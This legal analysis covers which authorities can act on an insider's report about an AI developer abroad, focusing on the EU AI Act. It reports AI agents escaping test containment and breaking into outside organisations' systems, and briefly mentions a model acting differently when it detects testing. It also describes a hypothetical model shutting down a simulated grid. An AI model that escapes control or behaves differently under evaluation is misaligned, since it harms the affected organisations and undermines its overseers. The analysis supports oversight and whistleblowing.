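# Who can act on an insider's report about an AI developer in another country

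## How a report about an AI developer comes under a country's authority

People inside an AI company sometimes learn of a danger well before outsiders do. An insider report is a warning about such a danger from an employee, contractor or former employee. National law largely determines which office may receive the report, who may investigate, and what remedy the reporter has if the company fires them. But a developer can train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second, sell it in a third and employ staff in a fourth, which often makes it unclear which country's law applies. Several countries may have a claim to authority over the case, or none may have a useful one.

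A hypothetical company based in Hangzhou, China, trains a large AI model in a data centre in Singapore, sells access to it in the European Union, and employs an engineer in London. While reading old test logs, the engineer finds a run in which the model worked out how to shut down a simulated city's electricity grid and then did so. Her managers know about the result, but they have left it out of all the company's safety publications and told her team to keep quiet. The model has harmed nobody so far. The engineer wants to tell someone who can act on what she found.

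### Receiving, acting and protecting

Whoever the engineer tells, three separate powers matter: the authority to receive her report officially, the authority to act on it by investigating the company or ordering something, and the authority to protect her from retaliation, for instance by making the company compensate her for a dismissal. When everything happens in one country, one government may well hold all three, so the differences between them are easy to miss. In the engineer's case, no single government holds all three.

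The obvious place for an engineer in London to report is the AI Office in Brussels, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their products. The office runs a secure channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which also applies to companies abroad that sell models in the EU. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people with a professional connection to a model's provider can anonymously submit reports in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies in this group. The Commission doesn't mention any requirement to live in the EU, so she appears to qualify.

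But the AI Office cannot give her back her job in London. If the company retaliates, it will do so there, and a British employment tribunal is the body that could hear her claim under UK whistleblowing law. Officials from Brussels or London also cannot enter the data centre in Singapore or the headquarters in Hangzhou and copy the test logs. Only the authorities in Singapore and China could do that, and she may not want to contact them.

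The European Commission opened its tool for reports of this kind in November 2025, but legal protection for its users was not due to start until August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported at the time. An insider who used it before then could rely on its encryption and the AI Office's discretion, but had little other protection if the employer found out.

None of the three powers would apply if a few facts were different. Suppose the company uses the model only internally, the engineer is a freelancer in a country with no whistleblower law, and neither Chinese nor Singaporean law requires a developer to disclose a bad test result. An official who received her email would have no legal basis for opening a case, and she would have no claim if the company ended her contract.

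### The grounds on which a state can claim authority

A state's jurisdiction is its power over people, property and events. A 2006 survey by the secretariat of the United Nations International Law Commission divides it into the powers to make rules, judge cases under them and enforce them. A state needs a sufficient connection to something outside its borders to apply its rules there, which is called extraterritorial reach, and the survey describes several kinds of connection.

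Territory is the simplest basis for a country's authority. Singapore can regulate a data centre in Singapore, and Britain can regulate how an employer treats a worker in London. A state may also claim authority over conduct if one essential part of it took place on its soil. A sale to a customer in Paris could count as an essential part, even if the training, testing and concealment all took place elsewhere.

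A state can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are, on the basis of nationality. China can therefore make rules for the Hangzhou company's conduct in Singapore and London. If the engineer is a Chinese citizen, China also has a recognised basis for restricting what she does in London, including what she tells foreign officials.

A state may also claim authority over conduct that took place wholly abroad because it had substantial effects at home. Lawyers call this the effects doctrine, and states have used it most in competition law. The United States led, against some international opposition. The EU criticised American practice harshly and later extended its own merger control to deals abroad, and South Korea wrote the idea into its competition statute in 2005. The United Nations survey also lists authority over foreign threats to a state's fundamental interests, such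 as its national security, and over injuries to its citizens abroad. Both have been more controversial in criminal law than authority based on territory or nationality, though states have become more accepting of them for terrorism and, in the case of threats to national interests, for some computer crime.

The effects doctrine is hard to apply to an insider report because the engineer is warning about something that has not happened. EU courts require effects that are foreseeable, immediate and substantial, a test that the president of the EU's General Court restated in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), a dispute over a Chinese maker of security scanners. A hidden test result might make an attack on a European grid foreseeable, but it is much harder to show that the attack would be immediate. Under the same case law, it is enough instead that the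 company carried out the practice in the Union. This is likely to be easier to show for a developer, so selling the model in Europe gives the EU a better claim than the effects the model might one day have there.

### Making a rule for conduct abroad and enforcing it there

A country may have grounds to make a rule without having the right to enforce it in another country's territory. Lawyers still trace this distinction to a collision on the high seas between the French mail steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt*, just before midnight on 2 August 1926. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* continued to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, on a charge of manslaughter. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that only French courts could try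 a French officer for his conduct aboard a French ship, and the two governments put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In its judgment of 7 September 1927, the Court accepted Turkey's framing and found no rule that forbade the prosecution. It held that states have wide discretion, within their own territory, to apply their laws and use their courts in cases involving people and acts abroad. It added that the collision had affected the Turkish ship, which the law treated like Turkish territory.

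But the same judgment held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. According to the United Nations survey, this means investigators may not look into crimes or arrest suspects in another state without its consent. Governments have broken this rule. The survey notes that the United States acknowledged searching data on Russian territory and justified the search by saying the data would otherwise have been lost.

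Turkey could prosecute Demons in practice because his ship put in at Constantinople. If it had gone to Marseille instead, Turkish law would still have applied to him, but Turkish police could not have arrested him. Managers who stay in Hangzhou are in much the same position towards the AI Office. It can send them demands and fine the company, but it can collect the fine or get the logs only if the company has a subsidiary or bank account within its reach, or wants to keep selling in Europe.

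The Nuctech case recently tested how far that reach extends. In April 2024 Commission officials inspected the company's offices in Poland and the Netherlands because they suspected that Chinese state subsidies were distorting the European market. They asked for the mailboxes of several employees. The local subsidiaries answered that the emails of those who were Chinese citizens were stored on the parent company's servers in China, and that handing them over could be a crime there. *FSR and Nuctech*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes keeping email on shared group servers as standard for many multinationals, and an AI developer could easily store its test logs the same way.

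The General Court's president refused to suspend the inspection. He reasoned that companies would have a motive to store their data outside the Union to frustrate investigations if the Commission could not ask for information held abroad. He also found that the subsidiaries had not shown that they lacked access to the emails, or that Chinese law forbade them to comply. His ruling concerned interim relief and left the main case open. The EU's highest court rejected Nuctech's appeal, Reuters reported in *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection*. Nuctech was still arguing at a hearing in the EU courts in April 2026 that the demands for data in China went too far, according to *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026).

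A month later, on 15 May 2026, China's Ministry of Justice declared the EU's cross-border measures in the case improper and forbade every organisation and individual to help carry them out. Geopolitechs translates the order in *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), and interprets the ban as covering lawyers, technical staff and service providers as well as the company. So the Commission put pressure on two companies in Europe to fetch what it wanted instead of sending anyone to China, and China used its power at home to stop them.

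When companies withhold data in trade cases, the Commission assumes the worst. Geopolitechs recounts an investigation of coated paper around 2010, in which Chinese banks withheld their loan records and the Commission substituted much higher foreign interest rates. This works for subsidies because a plausible interest rate is easy to find, but nobody can look up a substitute for the contents of a missing safety test.

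An insider is valuable across borders largely because she can tell officials about evidence their inspectors can't go and collect. The engineer has already seen the logs in Hangzhou, and if she can lawfully describe them, an official in London can learn what they contain from a conversation. That knowledge also puts her in danger, because a government that can forbid a subsidiary to cooperate can try to forbid her too.

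### Dangers that break no law

Even if the insider's report reaches an authority with a good claim to jurisdiction, officials there will want to know which law the company has broken, and it may not have broken any.

Most whistleblower statutes were passed in response to particular scandals. In the United States, the collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. These laws tend to protect only reports of the kind of wrongdoing that prompted them. A practical argument for this restriction is that a tribunal can compare an alleged breach with the text of a statute, but would struggle to decide whether an engineer's worry about a model justified handing over an employer's secrets. Some legislatures also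 list harms that a worker may report even if no one has broken a rule, such as danger to health or safety in UK law.

AI staff complained publicly about this in June 2024, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind; six stayed anonymous. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it concentrates on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". They also wrote that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

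The signatories called on companies to end agreements that bar criticism over risk, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and foster a culture that tolerates open criticism. They also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. A company can make such promises to all its staff at once, whether they work in London or Hangzhou, which no single legislature can easily do. But if the promise is not legally binding, the engineer depends on the goodwill of the managers she is reporting.

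*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that, as of autumn 2026, American law did not generally require developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. But listed companies must report a cyber incident that matters to investors, states require notice when personal data leaks, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents its safety. If the Hangzhou company were American and had said nothing about the grid test, it might well have broken none of these rules.

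Its engineer would also lack clear legal protection. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues found that most state laws cover only reports of illegality. They give the example of OpenAI, which disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had got past its internal controls and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that public-sector protections can extend to private employees when the government buys AI from their company.

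California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects reports of danger only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. A blackout across a large city could plausibly meet that threshold, but the engineer would have to judge this from one simulation run before she reported it. Late amendments also narrowed the group of people the law protects, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

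In August 2026 Congress was considering a broader rule, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would extend the "substantial and specific" danger standard to AI workers in private companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises a fair objection to that standard, which is that an employee may be unable to prove a specific danger because experts disagree so widely about the nature and timing of AI risks. It mentions an alternative proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The two approaches may differ less than they seem to, because Sayidali and colleagues note that Grassley's bill already requires only a reasonable belief, and that courts applying the older federal standard have not made employees wait for a catastrophe. The engineer would still need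 to name a specific danger. She probably could, using the grid test, but it would be much harder for a colleague who had only noticed that the model behaved differently when it seemed to detect that it was being tested.

Whether a company that works across borders has broken the law also depends on which countries' laws apply to it. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, and hiding a serious test result may breach them. If the Hangzhou company stopped selling in Europe and kept the model for its own staff, the logs and the danger would be the same, but the engineer might no longer have a breach to report to Brussels.

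## The EU AI Act and models sold into Europe from abroad

Whether the engineer in London has a breach to report to Brussels depends mostly on where her employer offers its model. Under Article 2, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies to every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The EU revised the Act in July 2026 but did not change this rule, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

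A provider is a company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even if it doesn't charge for it.

The Act treats models and AI systems separately. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applications, and a model is the main component inside it. Foreign companies can come under the Act through a system in two further ways. They can put it into service, which includes supplying it for their own use in the Union. They are also covered if they provide a system from abroad, or use one there in their business, and someone in the Union uses its output. This output rule applies only to AI systems, so a developer whose model is not on the market in Europe does not take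 on the Act's duties for models just because text the model generated is used there.

In July 2025 the European Commission published its reading of these terms in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines cover what counts as a provider, what counts as placing a model on the market, and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* (2025) that they are not binding, so a developer that reads the Act differently can still argue the point in court.

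### Four ways the model might reach Europe

Suppose the Hangzhou company sells access to its model over the internet, and a bank in Frankfurt pays for it. The model's parameters never leave Singapore, but the Act's definition requires only that the company supply the model for use on the Union market, which it does every time the bank sends a query. So the AI Office could act on the engineer's report.

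Timing could still prevent enforcement. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, but models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If the company first sold this model in Europe in the spring of 2025, it may not yet have broken any of those duties. The grace period probably covers few of today's most-used models, because AI developers replace their models quickly.

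Suppose instead that the company publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights, for free, and developers in Lisbon download them and run the model on their own machines. A free download can also count as making a model available if the company offers it in the course of a commercial activity. The AI Office would again have authority, but the engineer might have much less to report. Under the Act, providers don't have to draw up technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but the grid test isn't relevant to either.

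The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative because of its capabilities or impact. An insider can be unusually useful here, because outsiders can only estimate how much computation went into a model, whereas someone on the training team may know the figure. If the engineer reports that the company crossed the threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can designate the model, which ends the exemption. It could do little, however, about copies people have already downloaded.

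In the third version, the company blocks European users and does no business in the Union. It has not placed the model on the market there, so the AI Office has no power over it under the rules for models, however alarming the engineer's report is. But a software firm in Lyon might get the model through a partner in Singapore and build it into a product that it sells in France. The firm would be the provider of that product and would have to follow the rules for AI systems.

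It is harder to tell from the Act's definitions whether the firm in Lyon has also become the provider of the model. The firm did not develop the model or have anyone develop it, and the Act's category for importers covers companies that bring in AI systems, not models. If the firm modifies the model, it may become a provider in its own right, a question the Commission's guidelines address. Either way, the engineer's difficulty remains, because the people who know about the grid test work for a company with no duties in Europe, while any duties would fall on a French firm that has probably never heard of the test. Officials might make the best use of her report by asking the firm what it knows about the model, or by passing the report to the French authority that supervises the product.

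In the last version, the model stays abroad and only its output enters the EU. A recruitment company in Singapore uses the model to rank candidates and sends the rankings to an employer in Milan. The output rule brings the recruitment company under the Act, but only for its ranking tool. The model's developer has no duties under the rule unless it also provides the tool or uses it in its own business. Even then, the duties would be those for AI systems. The July 2026 amendments postponed the strictest of these, for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the earliest.

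In this last example, the AI Office could not open a case about the hidden test, and it might not be the right office for a complaint about the ranking tool. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains the July amendments, gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the developer's corporate group. The Office also supervises systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, so a complaint about an independent recruitment company's tool would probably go to the Italian authority.

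### Whether hiding the test breaks the Act

In the first version, the company sells access in Europe, and the engineer knows that it left the grid test out of its safety publications. The omission may be misleading, but the Act does not require providers to publish their test results. The only thing Article 53 requires every provider to publish is a summary of the content used for training.

Article 53 also requires a provider to keep technical documentation on the model, including its testing process and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. If the grid test is missing from those files as well, the company has probably broken the law. She should find out if she can do so safely and lawfully, because a report that the result is missing from the technical documentation is much stronger than one about a gap in a blog post. The company might reply that the run was an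 experiment and never part of its evaluation. A second duty could then become relevant, which is to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets. An electricity supplier planning to use the model would have good reason to think that this covered the grid test.

That excuse is much weaker if the model counts as one with systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of such models to conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave) and to assess and mitigate risks that could affect the Union. A model that can shut down a city's power in simulation is almost exactly the kind of thing this testing is meant to find. The duty to assess risks covers those from developing the model, as well as from selling or using it.

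The company did not, however, have to report the test as a serious incident. The Act limits that term to incidents and malfunctions that lead to actual harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the engineer's city was only simulated. A developer can therefore find a dangerous capability and have no duty to report it as an incident, though it must record the finding and deal with the risk.

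Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply with these duties. A company that does not sign the code must show another adequate way of complying, so the Hangzhou company could not escape Article 55 by declining to sign. But the code's additional commitments, including any promise about how companies should treat staff who raise concerns, would bind it only if it signed. Until July 2026 the Commission could approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, and its preamble describes such codes as having limited legal effect.

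The AI Office may monitor whether companies that have signed the code keep to it. Insiders can help here too, since they see whether a company follows its written safety procedures. But breaking a promise in the code isn't automatically a breach of the Act, and the company could still argue that it met the underlying duty another way.

### Getting the report to the AI Office

The European Commission offers three channels for complaints and reports under the AI Act, but only the anonymous whistleblower tool suits the engineer. The *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires people to identify themselves and leave contact details. So does the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, which takes signed forms from companies that build products on someone else's model. Both refer insiders to the whistleblower tool.

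AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, examined that tool when it opened. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that people working outside the EU can use the tool, and that they can report activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust as well as illegal ones. The engineer therefore does not need to work out which article her employer has broken before she writes. However, the AI Office can receive many reports on which it has no power to act. In the version where the company blocks European users, the office could reply that it can do nothing about her employer. AIWI notes that the office also refers cases outside its remit to the right channels in member states.

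According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive every report, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with a third party. The office has promised to confirm receipt within seven days and to report back on the outcome, normally within three months and at most within six. AIWI found the confidentiality rules stricter than those of other EU-level channels because the office had voluntarily adopted the standard that EU law sets for national authorities. AIWI had advised on the tool's policies, so it was not a disinterested reviewer, and it acknowledged that it could not check how the protections worked in practice.

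Some insiders had asked for a channel like this. In AIWI's 2025 survey, one person at a leading AI company wanted a place where staff could be certain that they were allowed to share what they knew. The tool partly meets that need, but the engineer's contract or Chinese law may still forbid her to send a document that an official is willing to read. AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer first. It also interprets the EU's rules against retaliation as covering people whose contracts fall under EU law, which probably excludes an engineer employed in London.

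The European Commission gives no usage figures on its page about the tool, so it is hard to know whether many insiders trust it or whether any report has led to an investigation.

Using the tool also does not make the engineer a party to the case. Article 89 gives companies that build on a model a right to complain about its provider, and the Commission must let them comment before it closes proceedings that began with their complaint. Insiders have no comparable right under the rules for models. If the office decides that her report isn't worth pursuing, she can expect to be told, because the office has promised feedback, but the Act gives her no way to make it reconsider.

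### What officials can do with it

The Commission's simplest power, under Article 91, is to request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state what the Commission wants, why and by when, and must warn the provider of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

An official who has read the engineer's report can ask the company for every run in which the model attacked a simulated electricity network, with dates. The company then has to disclose the grid test or risk a fine for a misleading answer. Without the report, the official could ask only for evaluation results in general, and the company could choose which ones to send. A false answer may also be easier to prove than a failure to assess risk properly, because officials already have the engineer's account of what the logs contain.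 However, the company could infer from such a precise request that someone has talked, and if only five people had read the logs, it might soon identify her. Officials could make the leak less obvious by asking about a wider group of tests.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, lets the European Commission demand access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, and can require the company to turn off any logging that would let it watch what the evaluators do.

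This partly solves a problem that Chinese law can create for European investigators. If the company can't or won't hand over logs from Hangzhou, officials who have access to the model can try to repeat the test. The engineer could tell them how her colleagues set up the simulation, which might save weeks of guesswork. A successful repeat would be better evidence than the logs, since it would show what the model can do now. A failure would prove less, because the company may have retrained the model since or the evaluators may have missed a detail of the original set-up. The tests still depend on the company's cooperation, since its servers are in Singapore.

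The AI Office can evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. It may do so particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The panel can raise an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk to the Union. If the evaluation gives serious and substantiated grounds for concern, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. For models on the European market, the EU can therefore act on many dangers that break no law.

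Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model poses systemic risk and the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This may be the most likely outcome in a case like the engineer's, since the company keeps its European customers and officials get safeguards without a long dispute over evidence in Hangzhou.

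When there is no time for that, the European Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and these can include keeping a model off the market. It needs both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects and a provisional finding that the provider has broken the Act. The missing documentation could matter here because officials could establish that breach quickly.

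The Commission can fine providers under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe could be difficult. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct, or from its end if the breach is continuing. Investigative steps such as a request for documents restart this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in the EU courts. The age of the engineer's test logs is therefore unlikely to be a problem in itself.

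The articles on models do not let officials search offices. The Digital Omnibus added that power, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. If the Hangzhou company also sells its own chatbot in Europe, officials investigating the chatbot can enter the company's premises in the Union, copy its records and question staff there. They can also order it to preserve data, which would help if the engineer feared that someone was about to delete the logs. But the company may have no premises in the Union, which no longer includes London.

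### The representative in Europe

Article 54 of the Act requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative in the Union, by written mandate, before it places a general-purpose model on the market. This gives officials someone to contact inside the Union. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. A provider that hasn't made a required appointment has broken the Act, and proving this takes no technical expertise.

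The representative has to check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations. It must also keep a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market. Unlike the Nuctech emails, an AI developer's technical documentation should therefore already be in Europe, and the representative must produce it when the AI Office makes a reasoned request. Officials could compare that copy with the engineer's account before the company in Hangzhou could revise the documentation. They would still be unable to get the raw logs, but they might not need the logs to establish that the documentation leaves out the grid test.

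A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The Act thus in effect requires one of the company's own contractors to report it. The engineer could send her evidence to the representative. A conscientious representative would have to take it seriously, and if the representative resigned, the company would need to find a replacement before launching another model in Europe.

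She would be taking a considerable risk, because the representative works for the company and might well ask it for an explanation. Article 54 does not require the representative to keep her identity secret. Some representatives may also know little beyond what their clients send them. The AI Office's tool is safer, and officials there can contact the representative without mentioning her.

### Whether the company will see her report

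If the Commission moves towards a fine, the company has a right to see the evidence as part of its defence. The procedural rules give it no access to the file until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. It then receives every document cited in the findings, with confidential information redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts normally see the whole file unredacted, after promising not to pass the contents on to the company. The Commission can withhold or redact a document even from them, but only in exceptional circumstances, where the likely harm to whoever submitted it outweighs its value to the defence.

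The regulation makes no specific provision for whistleblowers. It treats people who hand over documents voluntarily as having agreed that the Commission may grant access to those documents under these rules, which is in tension with the AI Office's promise to ask for consent before it reveals who they are. Officials could reconcile the two by using the engineer's report only as a lead, then getting the same facts from the company through a formal request, or from their own tests, and citing those in the findings. Her report might still be in the file, where the company's lawyers could ask to read it. An insider who sends in a screenshot showing her login name, or describes a meeting that only four people attended, may reveal her identity even if the Commission never names her. The engineer would do better to describe the test in a way that any of her colleagues could have done, and to ask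 the AI Office what will happen to her documents before she uploads them.

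## The EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, and models not yet on the market

The AI Office's powers over a model are clearest once the developer has put it on the European market. But developers often discover what a model can do while still testing it, and an insider may want to report a danger then. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems. The European Commission's response has become the first test of whether the AI Act covers such cases.

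### From the incidents to the planned investigations

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI said the models were its own and had escaped during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

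The Commission could not yet compel either company to answer questions, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. Within weeks, it used them to send leading developers a first round of requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, which Euractiv describes in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received the requests. Euractiv had also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act.

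On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One subject was whether these models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that Virkkunen also said that day that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents.

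Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under scrutiny. Both had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission had asked for more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies, which the spokesperson did not describe. Neither company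 immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a finding against either of them.

### The argument that the Act does not cover testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during tests. If the models were not yet on the market, the companies can argue that the Commission has nothing to investigate.

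Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes roughly this view. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service. The Act supports this view because it defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use for its intended purpose, and nobody has suggested that either company intended its agents to break into outside organisations.

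The definition of a general-purpose AI model leads to the same result. Article 3(63) excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under recital 97, providers' duties begin once a model is on the market. Courts use recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, to interpret its articles but not to override them. If this reading is right, the duties for models with systemic risk cannot apply to a prototype, because it is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model.

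Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank cep, similarly concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that developers have no clear channel for reporting an accident with an unreleased model, since the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of models already on the market. Küsters considers this a serious gap because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation has dealt with the same problem by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on flights by certified aircraft.

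Even if the reporting duty applied, the companies could dispute whether these were serious incidents. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it actually causes grave harm, and a break-in at a technology company may not qualify.

OpenAI may have more trouble relying on the premise that its models were unreleased. Küsters describes the model involved as unreleased, but the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists GPT-5.6 Sol among several models involved. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider has duties under the Act. The German broadcaster DW reports that GPT-5.6 launched earlier in July, after a delay that the US government requested.

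If a model took part in the break-in after its release, Article 2(8) probably does not protect OpenAI for that model's part in it. Officials would have to establish what each model did and when. An outsider could hardly work this out, but someone on the testing team could tell officials which records to request.

Both companies could also argue in their defence that the Commission may not fine them for what happened before it gained the power to fine providers. The incidents became public before then, although the duties already applied. The argument would be weaker if the Commission found that a failure to assess risks had continued into the autumn.

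### The Commission's case for reaching further

The Commission accepts that there is an exemption. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, and Euronews noted that the incident had affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

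This comparison shows why the Commission wants the power, but the Act does not clearly grant it. Article 2(8) depends on whether a developer has marketed a model or put it into service, and it has no exception for tests that go wrong. If such accidents had effects in Europe, the EU could have grounds under international law to regulate them, but the Commission would still have to show that EU legislators did so in this Act.

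The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses this phrase for temporary trials that a developer plans outside the laboratory, with prior official approval, to gather data and check that a system complies. An agent's accidental escape doesn't fit that description well, even though the agent is acting in the real world.

Bloomberg's sources mentioned another theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This looks more promising for the Commission because both companies also sell models in Europe. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control and cyber offence, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets these duties as applying throughout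 a model's lifecycle. They also cover the reasonably foreseeable ways a company might build the model into an agent.

If the escaped model was a later version of one already on sale, the Commission could argue that the developer's duty to assess the product includes learning from what the newer version did in the laboratory. If the two models are unrelated, the lifecycle argument becomes circular, because even if a duty lasts for a model's whole life, the Commission must first show that the duty applies to that model.

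Article 52 gives some support to the view that the Act applies before a model is on the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, so the two weeks can begin before training is complete. This rule would make little sense if the Act applied only once a model was on sale. The companies could reply that early notice only gives officials time to prepare for a launch, and that Article 52 creates no duty to report accidents or to announce a model that will never be launched.

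The harm to outsiders makes the Commission's position more sympathetic, but it doesn't fill the gap in the text. Other laws do apply to that harm, however. Research exempt from the AI Act must still comply with the rest of EU law. In the United States, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies on 14 October. Someone at OpenAI with evidence about the break-in might find an American authority that can act on it more easily than Brussels can.

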